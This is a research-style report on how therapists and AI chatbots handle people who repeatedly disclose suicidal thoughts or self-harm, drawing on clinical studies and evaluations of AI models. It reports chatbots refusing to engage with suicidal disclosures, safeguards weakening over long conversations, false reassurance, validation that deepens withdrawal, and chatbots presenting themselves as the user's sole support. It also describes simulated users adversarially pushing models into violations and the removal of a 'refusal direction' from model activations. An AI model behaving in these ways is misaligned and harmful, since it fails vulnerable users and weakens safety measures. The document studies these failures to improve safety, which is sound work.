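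Under a Dutch guideline for treating adults, clinicians should take chronic suicidal behaviour seriously every time, but be cautious about responding with immediate safety measures. They should look for what keeps the distress going and appeal to the patient's ability to make decisions. They should stay alert for acute danger on top of the chronic risk, and consider more intensive care if acute danger appears.

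Van de Koppel, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Treatment policy for female adolescents in the grip of chronic suicidality*, describe what can happen when safety measures displace treatment. An 18-year-old woman died by suicide after four years of treatment for depression, anxiety and an eating disorder. Each stay in a crisis unit helped only briefly, and her care focused increasingly on keeping her safe and less on the problems that put her in danger. Several treatment programmes turned her down because her case was too complex.

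Van de Koppel and colleagues recommend that therapists sometimes "decelerate and tolerate". The therapist stays warm and available but holds back from crisis admission and other restrictive measures, after explaining the reasons to the patient and family. This advice rests on expert opinion, and one patient's death can't show that a different approach would have saved her.

A chatbot can't safely copy all of a therapist's approach to repeated disclosures. A therapist who decides to tolerate a risk knows the patient, has colleagues to consult and can change course the next day. A chatbot can respond just as calmly, but it has no comparable basis for deciding that a danger is tolerable.

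### Comparing people with their usual state

Clinicians have traditionally summed up suicide risk as low, moderate or high, but these labels predict poorly and don't say what to do next. Pisani, Murrie and Silverman (2015), in *Reformulating Suicide Risk Formulation*, propose four judgements instead:

- Risk status is the person's risk compared with a stated group, such as the other patients of the same clinic. It depends mostly on lasting facts, such as earlier suicide attempts.
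- Risk state is the person's risk now compared with their own risk at another time. It depends on things that change, such as recent statements, symptoms and stress.
- Available resources are the people and services that could help in a crisis today. A sister who lives nearby and answers her phone counts, but a general strength such as being religious may not.
- Foreseeable changes are events that could quickly raise or lower the risk, such as a breakup. The clinician and patient plan for each one in advance.

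Their example is a 54-year-old man who ticked "nearly every day" on a routine questionnaire's item about being better off dead. His marriage had been in crisis for six months, during which he had attempted suicide. His risk status was higher than the general population's, similar to that of the clinic's other depressed outpatients and lower than that of people admitted to the ward. His risk state was higher than before the crisis but about the same as in recent months. Nothing had happened that day except that the questionnaire had picked up the problem. He had two resources, his wife and a doctor he trusted, and the most worrying foreseeable change was that his wife might leave him.

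A first disclosure to a chatbot can be like that questionnaire, because the thoughts are new to the chatbot but the person may have had them for ten years. By the tenth disclosure, they aren't new to the chatbot either, and the useful question is whether anything has changed.

When someone often mentions suicidal thoughts, a chatbot can learn far more from a change in what they say than from another mention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone talks to a chatbot on 1,000 evenings and is in acute danger on five of them. They mention suicidal thoughts on all five, but also on 750 of the other 995, so a mention raises the chance of acute danger only from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 150. Now suppose they talk about a specific plan, which is unusual for them, on three of the dangerous evenings and ten of the others. When they mention a plan, the chance of acute danger is 3 in 13, or about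 23%. Most of those evenings would still be false alarms, and a chatbot that looked only for plans would miss two of the dangerous evenings.

Someone can be at high risk for months without getting any worse, so risk status is a separate judgement from whether the person's condition has changed. A person with several past attempts who feels the same as last week still needs care from a clinician.

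Pisani and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to test whether their approach leads to better decisions or outcomes. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* also describes a practical problem at one service, where after a year staff used the approach only for people on the suicide prevention pathway, partly because it didn't cover other risks. Comparing patients with their own baseline is sensible and widely taught, but nobody has shown that it saves lives.

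### How quickly do suicidal thoughts change?

*Don't Miss the Moment* (Kivelä, van der Does and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 23 studies that tracked suicidal ideation by sending people short surveys on their phones several times a day. Ideation often changed substantially within hours or days, and people whose ideation was more severe on average also had larger swings.

Patterns of suicidal thinking differ between people. In one of the studies, 51 adults who had recently attempted suicide answered surveys four times a day for four weeks, and their responses fell into five patterns. Some people had severe thoughts that hardly varied, and others had equally severe thoughts that rose and fell sharply. The same five patterns appeared among 32 psychiatric inpatients. A very bad evening is therefore normal for some people and a warning sign for others, so a baseline has to include the person's usual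 range as well as their average.

Few studies found anything that predicted later suicidal thoughts better than earlier suicidal thoughts did, but sleep was one of the more promising candidates. Among 51 adults with current suicidal thoughts, how long and how well they slept predicted those thoughts the next day, but daytime thoughts did not predict that night's sleep. *Examining contemporaneous and temporal associations of real-time suicidal ideation using network analysis* also lists abrupt changes in sleep or mood as possible signs of immediate danger. A chatbot can easily ask about sleep, and someone tired of questions about suicide may not mind answering.

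But a chatbot can't track these changes as well as the researchers could. They surveyed participants at set or random times, including when participants felt fine, while a chatbot gets messages only when people choose to write. If someone writes mostly on bad nights, the chat history will make their usual state look worse than it is, and an unusually bad night may not stand out. The person may also stop writing when things get worse. The chatbot should therefore ask "is tonight different from usual for you?" rather than rely on the chat history.

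### Is it safe to keep asking?

Reviews have found that asking about suicide doesn't create suicidal thoughts in people who had none or increase risk in people who already have them, and that it may slightly reduce distress. Many people nonetheless worry that asking will put the idea in someone's head. In a 2015 survey cited in *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide*, 65% of research ethics committee members were concerned that suicide research might increase participants' risk.

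Repeated questions appear to be safe too. Kivelä and colleagues found no systematic worsening of mood or suicidal ideation, even though inpatients in some studies received questions up to ten times a day for six days. But the participants had volunteered and were answering short, fixed questions for a few weeks at most. The findings support asking a brief, direct question in each conversation about self-harm, but they can't show that an hour of detailed discussion every night is safe.

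Asking about suicidality is also more reliable than guessing. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* used software to judge from people's written answers how much support they needed. The software tended to miss suicidality until the researchers added an explicit question about it.

### Two opposite mistakes

A chatbot that treats every disclosure as a new emergency will ask the same questions and list the same services each time. The person learns that mentioning self-harm ends the ordinary conversation, so they may stop mentioning it. Repeating the script also takes time that could be spent discussing whatever keeps bringing the thoughts back. According to *Function and Psychotherapy of Chronic Suicidality in Borderline Personality Disorder*, there is little evidence that even much stronger measures (ending treatment, referring patients elsewhere or admitting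 them against their will) reduce suicide risk.

The opposite mistake is to get used to the disclosures. *Treatment of patients with borderline personality disorder in the emergency room* reports that about a quarter of people with the disorder who died by suicide had been to an emergency department in the six weeks before their deaths. This shows that someone who comes back repeatedly can still be in serious danger, and acute danger is hard to recognise in a patient who often talks about suicide. The figure doesn't prove that staff dismissed these patients, since many patients who survive also visit emergency departments.

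A developer who wants fewer repetitive crisis messages could train a model to treat familiar disclosures as routine, but the model might then respond the same way when the person is in more danger than usual. The safest compromise is probably to check for danger briefly every time, and to go further only when an answer is new or worrying.

### Can attention reinforce self-harm?

Some therapists also worry that extra warmth and attention after self-harm may make a person more likely to do it again, even if they never intend to use self-harm to get that response. Psychologists call this reinforcement.

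In standard dialectical behavior therapy (DBT), patients can normally phone their therapist between sessions for help using their skills, but not for 24 hours after self-injury or a suicide attempt. Chapman (2019), in *Phone Coaching in Dialectical Behavior Therapy*, explains that the rule is meant to make help available before self-harm rather than as a result of it. Therapists encourage patients to call well before a crisis.

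Chapman supports the rule with a study in which 60 people who repeatedly self-injured kept a daily diary for two weeks. Among those who said someone else knew about their self-injury, receiving support after an episode predicted self-injury the next day. But a worse episode may both attract more support and be more likely to lead to another, regardless of how others respond.

Other evidence suggests that support protects against self-harm. In a study summarised in *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Self-Harm Thoughts and Behaviors*, the odds of self-injury were about a third lower after support from staff (odds ratio 0.67, 0.50 to 0.90). Support from family had a similar association, but support from friends made no difference. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the previous study, because they concern support in general, not support in response to self-harm. Steady support could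 help even if a sudden increase after each episode does not.

The contact trials fit this distinction. Letters and texts arrived on a schedule, whether or not the person had self-harmed, so they could hardly have rewarded self-harm. Patients given the emergency card had to ask for help, and among patients with a history of self-harm, repetition was more common in those given the card. But this subgroup result is weak evidence that the card reinforced self-harm.

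Social reward probably isn't the main reason most people self-harm. *Strategies to Deal With Suicide and Non-suicidal Self-Injury in Borderline Personality Disorder* (Prada, Perroud and colleagues, 2018) first explains self-injury as a way to quickly relieve unbearable emotion, and gives more help from other people as a possible further consequence. Chapman describes a patient who found phoning so embarrassing that a call after self-injury might have felt more like a punishment than a reward.

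Withdrawing contact can do harm. Lawson and Farquharson (2025), in *First do no harm*, interviewed eight people who had experienced negative effects from DBT. One, Sophie, said being told to wait 24 hours felt like "a rejection" and that her self-injury escalated. They deliberately recruited people with bad experiences, so the study can't show how common such harm is. Some DBT experts consider the 24-hour rule unsuitable for most adolescents, who may be less able to judge whether they need medical care or to get it.

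No trial appears to have tested the rule on its own. *Reviewing the availability, efficacy and clinical utility of Telepsychology* found no randomised trials of what phone coaching adds to DBT. In one observational study, patients who had more contact between sessions stayed in treatment longer and were more satisfied, but patients who were doing well may have been more willing to call.

A chatbot shouldn't adopt DBT's 24-hour rule. A DBT therapist explains the rule in advance, helps the patient plan for the time between contacts, and sees them again soon. Many chatbot users have no such arrangement, and someone who has just harmed themselves may need medical attention.

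Chapman suggests that therapists who speak to a patient soon after self-harm get to work quickly and avoid being warmer than usual. Deliberate coolness is risky in a chatbot because the user could easily take it as rejection, so it would be better to show more interest at other times. The Carlat Report gives a similar example from hospital wards, where patients who may use the call button only in emergencies can escalate their behaviour, and short, regular staff visits work better. If Priya mentions that work went well on Tuesday, the chatbot can show as much interest in that as in a bad night.

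### When the chatbot becomes the main way of coping

Chapman once had a patient who phoned several times a week, always felt better afterwards and thanked him warmly. Chapman took some time to notice that the calls weren't becoming less frequent. Phoning had become the man's main way of managing his emotions. They discussed this openly, then gradually reduced the calls while the patient practised other ways of coping.

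A slight feeling of dread when the man's number appeared alerted Chapman. A chatbot doesn't get tired, so it lacks that warning, and it is available for as long as the user wants. Phone coaching in DBT is much more limited. In a study Chapman cites, calls lasted about six minutes on average. *Phone coaching in Dialectical Behavior Therapy* (Oliveira and Rizvi, 2018) reports an average of 2.55 contacts per patient per month. Four of the 35 people who completed treatment accounted for 56% of the contacts, so a developer who looked only at average use could miss the people who rely on a chatbot most.

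Telling someone about a bad day can be a relief. Coming back to talk again isn't a problem in itself, but it becomes one when the person repeats the same account every night and nothing else changes. Similarly, someone who asks every evening whether they are a burden may be reassured when the chatbot says no, but need to hear it again the next day. Some users in research cited by Peart and colleagues said a chatbot's follow-up questions led them back to the same worries and made it hard to end the conversation.

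Peart and colleagues also cite a four-week randomised study of 981 people, in which those who used a chatbot more each day reported more loneliness and less socialising. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice versions, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, but not to an amount of use. Heavy use could therefore have made people lonelier, or lonely people could have used the chatbot more. The participants also weren't chosen because they self-harmed.

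*The Impact of Suicidality-Related Internet Use* has a similar limitation. In this large Japanese study, people who had disclosed suicidal ideation online later had more of it, and those who had consulted anonymous strangers about their mental health had more depression and anxiety. The researchers interpret this as an effect of internet use, but people may have gone online because they were already getting worse. These studies are a reason to watch for reliance, but they don't show that a chatbot should turn people away.

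In *Phone Coaching in DBT (Part 2)* (2019), Chapman advises therapists who get long or frequent calls to raise the pattern openly and ask the patient for ideas. A chatbot could do the same at a calm moment. It could also stop ending every reply with a question, so that the person can leave without feeling rude. Cutting someone off after a fixed number of messages would be much riskier, since the limit might fall in the middle of a crisis.

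### The first, fifth and twentieth disclosure

Suppose Owen has agreed to let a chatbot use their earlier conversations, and he tells it that he wishes he wouldn't wake up.

When Owen first tells the chatbot about his suicidal thoughts, it knows nothing about what is usual for him. It thanks him for telling it and asks directly whether he is thinking about killing himself, whether he has a plan and whether he might act on it tonight. It also asks whether he has hurt himself and needs medical care. Owen says he has had these thoughts on most Sundays since he was 19, sometimes injures himself without wanting to die, and isn't hurt or planning anything now. The chatbot gives him the number for Samaritans and tells him he doesn't have to be in immediate danger to call. When it asks who else knows, he says nobody does. It also asks what could make things much worse, and he says his girlfriend,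 Beth, leaving him would.

Little has changed by the fifth disclosure, a month later. The chatbot might write: "That sounds like another rough Sunday. Are you having any thoughts of acting on it, or is anything different tonight?" Owen says no. The chatbot then asks him to go through the evening, starting from before the thoughts began, and they find that the thoughts usually start when he checks his work email. DBT therapists use a more thorough version of this exercise, called chain analysis, to find points where a patient could do something differently. Owen decides to leave his laptop at work next weekend. The chatbot mentions Samaritans in one sentence and asks whether he has thought any more about telling Beth.

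By the twentieth disclosure, five months later, Owen still hasn't told anyone else. The chatbot asks the same short safety question, then brings up the pattern: "We've talked about this most Sundays since spring. I'm glad you tell me, but I don't think I'm enough help on my own." It offers to help him write three lines to show his GP. If he says no, it asks what worries him about telling someone and suggests a smaller step, such as telling Beth only that Sundays are hard. It keeps talking with him whether or not he agrees.

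| Part of the reply when little has changed | First | Fifth | Twentieth | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety questions | Thoughts, plan, intent and injury | One direct question, with more if needed | The same | Clinicians widely agree on asking directly. The shorter version is an inference. |
| Comparison with usual | Ask what is usual | Ask what is different | Ask again, and look at the past months | An established clinical approach, but untested with chatbots |
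| Crisis line | Explain it | Mention it briefly | Mention it briefly | Offering it is standard. How often to repeat it is an inference. |
| Follow-up | Ask what could make things worse | Ask what led up to tonight | Discuss what has and hasn't helped | Common in therapy, but untested with chatbots |
| Other people | Ask who knows | Return to the question | Make this the main aim | Clinicians agree that lasting suicidal thoughts need professional care. The timing is an inference. |

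Even experts might disagree about the details. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly, because they prioritized safety, engagement and the person's culture differently. The numbers five and twenty are only examples, and twenty disclosures in one night would be an urgent change rather than a long-standing pattern.

If something has changed for the worse, the chatbot should return to the full safety questions, no matter how many earlier disclosures there have been. Suppose that in his fifth disclosure, Owen writes that Beth has moved out, which he had said was his greatest fear. The chatbot asks again about intent and plans, and asks who could be with him tonight. At the twentieth, he might write at four in the morning after three nights without sleep and say for the first time that he has chosen a date. This is an emergency,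 even after nineteen similar conversations, and the priority is to get a person involved immediately. The clinical guidance clearly calls for a stronger response to acute danger, even when the underlying thoughts are old.

Changes for the better deserve attention too. If Owen mentions in passing that he has had two quiet Sundays in a row, the chatbot can ask what he did on them. He might not have noticed that he saw his brother both weekends.

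## How do current models respond as disclosures accumulate?

Owen's imaginary chatbot responded as attentively to his twentieth disclosure as to his first, but real chatbots have not always done so. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. It said ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline number when someone first mentioned suicidal intent, then break the company's rules many messages later. OpenAI has since released several generations of models, and researchers have tried to measure how much of the problem remains.

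### What the developers report

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model that October. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the company found that replies about suicide and self-harm followed its rules 91% of the time, up from 77%. Replies about emotional dependence on the chatbot did so 97% of the time, up from 50%. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1. Each company wrote its own rules and test, so the percentages don't show which model is safer.

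The system card for GPT-5.1 (the safety report released with the model) describes OpenAI's offline tests as close to a worst case, so these aren't everyday failure rates either. The tests are typically very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models, and the new model has to recover from mistakes it didn't make. That is a good way to look for the breakdown OpenAI described in August. But the main measure in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* is whether another language model finds anything in a reply that the rules forbid, so a reply can pass while ignoring what the person has been saying for weeks.

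### The same distress in one message or five

Developers usually test models on conversations in which the user states their distress clearly, but Peart and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute tested conversations in which it comes out gradually. They worked with three community mental health support workers in London to write nine scenarios, covering depression, psychosis and domestic abuse, each at three levels of concern. All nine used the same 21-message conversation, in which a young person asks for help with everyday tasks such as cooking pasta or replying to a friend.

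The user also gives five hints that something is wrong. In the depression scenarios, these are poor sleep, low appetite, trouble concentrating, low motivation and withdrawal from other people. One version puts all five hints in the last message, while the other puts one in every fifth message. Two of the support workers independently rated how strongly a model should respond, on a five-step scale from no acknowledgement to putting the person's safety before the task. They agreed in 15 of 18 cases, and the researchers used the lower rating in the other three.

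Across more than 7,400 conversations in June and July 2026, all six models responded more weakly when the hints were spread out.

| Model | Met the standard, hints together | Met the standard, hints spread out | Suggested some support, hints spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
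| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

The last column shows that most models did not simply ignore the user. GPT-5.5 usually suggested some support, but the support workers wanted more than a gentle suggestion in eight of the nine scenarios. Grok 4.3, however, failed to acknowledge the distress in 57% of the spread-out conversations, compared with 1% when the hints came together. The support workers' expectations barely changed between the two versions.

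The gap may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because Peart and colleagues graded only the reply to the last message. A model that had urged the user to see a doctor five messages earlier got no credit for it. The grader was itself a Claude model, which could be a concern, but its scores agreed closely with those of one of the researchers, who scored 80 replies without knowing which version they came from.

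None of the hints mentioned self-harm, so the results don't show how these models respond to someone who says openly that they have hurt themselves again. The results are more relevant to conversations between disclosures. If Owen mentions on Tuesday that he isn't sleeping, on Thursday that he skipped lunch with his brother, and on Saturday that he can't concentrate, those remarks could be the only sign that this Sunday will be worse than usual.

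Peart and colleagues also describe an earlier study that did concern suicide risk. In that study, three assistants intervened appropriately in 87.5% of cases when they received all of a user's statements in one prompt, but in 50% when the same statements arrived over five messages. The combined prompt also told the assistants to consider every earlier statement, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

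### Pulling away as the person says more

In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues recruited 43 US therapists and trainees to play fictional clients. In each of seven messages, the clients revealed one new risk factor, such as hopelessness, a past suicide attempt or past self-injury. The participants wrote the messages in their own words and rated all 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, an open model released in 2025.

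The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek help. It became more likely to acknowledge the risk as the client disclosed more. But it invited the client to keep talking about the problem in only 14% of replies, and did so less often as the conversation went on. When the seventh message mentioned past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8%, about a sixth of the chance when the first message mentioned it. Someone who has just made a seventh painful disclosure in a row could easily take the lack of an invitation as a hint to stop.

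Each message made the conversation longer and added a new risk factor, so the study can't show which change made the model withdraw. It also tested only one model, which was never among the strongest, and newer chatbots seem to have the opposite tendency.

### What happens when the person declines help

Newer chatbots generally offer to keep talking. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in September 2026 with 2,550 scripted conversations. The user disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined referrals up to ten times, then changed the subject to medieval history. Every chatbot referred the user to outside help at first, but they differed widely in how long they continued after the user refused. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after one refusal, whereas Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through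 an average of 9.94 of the ten refusals.

The four Claude models rarely mentioned outside help again, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its referral and then, once the subject had changed, asked about safety in only 0.7% of replies. Neither approach is clearly right. Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help after a refusal, only 173 (2%) asked what was stopping the person from seeking it, even though the Koko trial suggests that this question may be the useful part.

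In all five cases where Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions of the same chatbot, the newer one stopped making referrals sooner. That isn't necessarily a step backwards, since a tenth referral probably adds little. More worryingly, chatbots that stopped sooner were much more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support instead (a correlation of −0.80 across the 17 chatbots). That may be kind in a single conversation, but over five months of Sunday conversations it could help keep Owen from telling anyone else.

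The chatbots responded to how serious the disclosure was, but unevenly. Users who expressed intent to act, rather than a passive wish to be dead, got only 1.26 more rounds of referral on average, but the odds of the chatbot returning to the referral after the change of subject were about ten times as high.

Unlike a script, real people explain their refusals and change their minds. Nepal and colleagues also accessed the models directly, as did Peart and colleagues, without the extra instructions and safety layers that a company may add to its app. The apps may therefore behave better or worse than either study suggests.

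### When refusing to talk is the failure

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. Someone who says they want to die usually isn't making one, but they may use similar words, and a model may refuse to engage with them at all. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, treat such refusals as a safety failure in their own right. They gave eight models about 3,200 social media posts, most of them about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Depending on the dataset, Phi-4-mini, a small open model, refused or deflected 21% to 28% of the posts, Llama-3.1-8B 10% to 19%, and GPT-4o-mini 3% to 7%. The other five hardly ever did.

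Models that engaged with the person could still reply badly. Depending on the model, 18% to 64% of replies to posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts had at least one problem on a 29-item checklist of faults such as inattention, stigma and false information.

The researchers then tried two remedies. One was to give the model a label listing the themes of suicidal thinking that a classifier had found in the post. This made the models engage more often, but on the Reddit posts it significantly increased the share of flawed replies in four of the eight models and reduced it in none. With GPT-4o-mini, for example, the share rose from 39% to 57%. Some labelled posts in the other datasets received more replies with irrelevant sources of help or inappropriate advice to escalate.

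The other remedy was a protocol written with clinicians. It covered how to acknowledge the disclosure, when to check on immediate safety, how to point towards support and what to leave to professionals, with different instructions for three levels of concern. The protocol alone significantly reduced flawed replies in 22 of 24 comparisons, and it also reduced refusals in the models that refused most. With both the protocol and the labels, only 2% to 3% of replies to the Reddit posts had a flagged problem.

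Goel and colleagues also studied why the models refused by examining their activations, the lists of numbers a language model uses internally to represent text. They averaged the activations produced by ordinary harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result is a "refusal direction". The further a message's activations lie along it, the more likely the model is to refuse. None of the requests concerned suicide or self-harm, yet the direction predicted which disclosures Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B would refuse.

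Removing this direction from the two models almost eliminated explicit refusals, but it made the replies worse. In one set of posts, the share of Phi-4-mini's replies with a flagged problem rose from 45% to 71%. When the researchers instead restored the part of the refusal signal that the protocol had suppressed, Phi-4-mini refused more often again, but under 4% of its replies were flagged. The protocol must therefore change what the model writes once it engages, as well as reducing refusals.

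This is encouraging for developers because written instructions are easy to add. However, the protocol's instructions largely match the checklist's criteria, and a language model did the scoring, so part of the improvement may just reflect the models following instructions. The posts were also single messages, and a protocol that works on a first disclosure could still lead a model to repeat the same paragraph across twenty disclosures.

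### How tests with simulated users work

Many researchers test chatbots by having one language model play the user and another grade the conversation. They do this because a fixed script can't react to the chatbot's replies, and asking people in crisis to test unproven software would be unethical.

VERA-MH, an open-source test led by the mental health company Spring Health, uses ten user profiles that clinicians wrote to vary in suicide risk and openness about it. To validate the test, Bentley, Belli and colleagues generated 90 conversations of up to 20 turns with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro (*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, 2026). The grader checks whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk, asked about them directly, guided the user towards human care, was supportive and respected the limits of what an AI should do. It rates each point by the worst thing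 the chatbot did. The most common serious failure was not asking about risk. In half of the conversations, the grader found that the chatbot had failed to establish whether the user was suicidal or in danger.

*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, which combines five user vulnerabilities, such as depression and psychosis, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or permission to do something risky. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations, and scored every turn for 13 kinds of risk. Concerning behaviour tended to increase over a conversation, though the chatbot sometimes recovered. Apart from xAI's Grok, newer models were generally safer than older ones.

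The name refers to a loop in which responses that would normally be kind worsen the user's particular problem, even though each one could look acceptable by itself. For example, a depressed user says that everything is hopeless, the chatbot calls their withdrawal understandable, the user feels understood and withdraws further, and the chatbot validates that too.

In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) used 50 simulated patients to push DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 towards specific mistakes in conversations of up to 20 turns. Some patients followed a planned escalation, and others adapted to any sign that the chatbot was giving way. In both cases, the chatbot made one of these mistakes in almost 90% of conversations. This took about nine turns on average with the planned escalation and fewer than five with the adaptive patients.

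The most common violation was false reassurance, such as promising that someone would definitely be fine. It made up 56.5% of violations with the planned escalation and 48.5% with the adaptive patients. Taking on a professional role came next, followed by language that encouraged dependence. Replies that condoned self-harm were rare. However, each conversation ended at the first violation, so the test could not detect worse ones that might have come later.

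False reassurance is a particular problem for someone who already comes back every evening to be reassured, and the chatbot cannot verify that its promise is true.

These results show what chatbots can be pushed into, but not how often it happens with ordinary users. Cheng's simulated patients tried to cause a violation, and SIM-VAIL's simulated users were designed to probe for weaknesses. If they pressed harder as the conversation went on, some of the increase in risk came from that pressure rather than the conversation's length. The nine models in SIM-VAIL and the three in Cheng's test are also at least a generation old.

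### Do clinicians agree with the scores?

Bentley and colleagues had three clinicians rate each of their 90 conversations using the same rules as the automated grader. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the grader's ratings agreed with the clinicians' majority view (0.81) about as well as the clinicians' ratings agreed with one another (0.77).

When the researchers compared the clinicians' ratings in pairs, 229 of the 1,350 pairs still differed. In 63 of those, one clinician rated an aspect of a conversation "best practice" and the other rated the same aspect "high potential for harm". The automated graders missed 15% to 23% of what a majority of the clinicians considered potentially harmful, depending on the model used.

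The three psychiatrists who rated 360 chatbot replies in the study mentioned earlier agreed with each other much less, because they had different priorities. Bentley's clinicians had the same employer, trained together on detailed rules and received feedback along the way. Their higher agreement shows that people can learn to apply the VERA-MH rules consistently, but not that other clinicians would choose those rules. The rules also barely cover a twentieth disclosure. For example, a chatbot loses marks for repeating safety questions without a sign of increased risk, whereas a therapist who has known someone for years might ask every week.

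The simulated users were less convincing than the grading. Clinicians rated the users' communication as only "somewhat realistic", and some said the users repeated themselves. Only 36.5% of clinicians' ratings of a user's openness matched that user's profile. This weakens the test for guarded users, whose risk a chatbot is most likely to miss.

### What 20,000 real conversations add

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined real conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. They randomly selected 20,000 conversations from September and December 2025 and used a language model to flag those that might involve suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Of the 800 it flagged, Ash's separate safety classifier had already caught 456. Clinicians reviewed the rest and confirmed 80 that the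 classifier had missed. Ash itself had given crisis resources in 77 of those 80.

The other three concerned self-injury without suicidal intent. In one, Ash got the user to commit to contacting another person but didn't give a hotline number until two conversations later. In another, Ash talked the user through an urge to self-harm without mentioning crisis services. The user had received their contact details a week earlier and got them again three days later, and wrote afterwards that the urge had gone away. The audit judged each conversation separately and counted both as failures, but someone reading the whole history might have judged them differently.

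The overall failure rate looks very low, but that figure depends on whether the first model flagged the right conversations. As a check, clinicians read a random sample of 600 conversations and found six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Ash had given crisis resources in all six. This is reassuring about the system as a whole, but with only six cases, the true rate at which Ash gives crisis resources could be as low as 54%. The audit also measured only whether the user received those resources, not whether the rest of the reply was good.

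Real users also did things that no simulation had included. One user worked out a private code with Ash for different levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in that code, the messages did not trigger the safety classifier, though a friend who had been there when they invented it would have understood immediately.

### Sixty sessions with the same user

None of the studies so far followed one person for long. The simulated conversations lasted about 20 turns, and even the audit of Ash sampled separate conversations from different users. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test over months. The researchers built simulated users from the chat histories of 22 people, who had each donated at least six months of conversations. Each simulated user had 60 sessions with Gemma 4, an open model that the researchers had given a memory. In two thirds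 of the 14,256 simulations, the user had a crisis halfway through that involved suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. Half of those users never mentioned it again, and the others mentioned it one to three more times.

The assistant gave openly bad advice in about 2% of sessions after a crisis, but it left out needed support much more often. When the user didn't bring up the crisis again, the assistant omitted support that clinicians considered necessary in 61% of sessions about self-harm and 59% of those about suicidal ideation. When the user did bring it up, the figures fell to 38% and 31%. The most common omissions were failing to follow up and failing to help plan a next step. Having the earlier disclosure in memory was not enough to make the assistant ask how things were going, so better notes, such as OpenAI's safety summaries, may not solve the problem by themselves.

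It also gave some advice too early, for example by urging long-term changes on someone who was still struggling to get through the day. This was true of 7.4% of its advice after a crisis, compared with 2.3% in matched calm stretches of the same conversations. The problem was worst with users who returned to the crisis, became very upset and then disengaged. Users who are stuck like this probably need patience more than a plan, but they got premature advice 18% of the time, compared with 10% for users who were steadily recovering.

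These results come from one open model, with a memory system the researchers built, in conversations with software instead of people. They concern a single crisis and its aftermath. Nobody appears to have published a test in which the same user discloses self-harm every week for months, and no study has followed real people who do this and recorded how the replies change.

Such a study could use real conversations instead of simulated ones. The donors in Min's study had a median of 364 sessions each, which shows that some people will share long histories if researchers ask properly and protect their privacy. Researchers could invite people who have told a chatbot about self-harm for months to do the same. Clinicians could then compare the chatbot's replies to each donor's first and thirtieth disclosures, and ask the donors who else knew about the self-harm by the thirtieth.

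## What should carry over from one conversation to the next?

The assistant in Min's study remembered its users' crises but often failed to ask about them. Hospitals have a similar problem when a patient goes home. The notes exist, but the next clinician may not have read them, or the patient may never see that clinician.

Health researchers call the remedy continuity of care. *Relational continuity may give better clinical outcomes* (Engström, Hansson and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds. Informational continuity means whoever is helping now knows what happened before. Management continuity means services coordinate treatment as the patient's needs change. Relational continuity means the patient keeps seeing the same clinician or team. Memory gives a chatbot some informational continuity, but the other two kinds depend on people and on the company's decisions.

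### The weeks after leaving hospital

The strongest argument for continuity comes from suicide rates after psychiatric hospital stays. *Time to suicide after psychiatric inpatient discharge* cites pooled rates of about 2,950 suicides per 100,000 person-years in the first week, 2,060 in the first month and 494 over one to five years. Because these are annual rates, the first means that roughly 1 patient in 1,800 dies by suicide during that week. Hospitals admit people because they are in danger, so the high rate doesn't show that discharge causes the deaths, but the steep fall suggests that help is most urgent soon after discharge.

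NCISH (2026), the UK's national inquiry into suicide by mental health patients, found that the risk after discharge is now highest on days 4 and 6.

Homan and colleagues cite an estimate that only 35% of patients attend a follow-up appointment within a week of discharge, and 55% within a month. *Follow-Up Timing After Discharge and Suicide Risk* (Che, Gwon and Kim, 2023) reports rates of 34.6% and 64.5% among 76,462 Korean patients. *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* (Van Gelderen, Marquard and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies of people who died soon after discharge, in which about half had died before their first follow-up appointment.

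It is harder to show that earlier appointments prevent deaths. In the Korean study, patients seen within a week had a lower risk of suicide than those not seen within 30 days (hazard ratio 0.82). But the ratio was almost the same for people first seen in the second week (0.83) or later in the month (0.86), so attending at all seemed to matter more than attending early. People who attend may also differ from people who don't, and Che and colleagues counted deaths only from day 30, which leaves out the most dangerous weeks.

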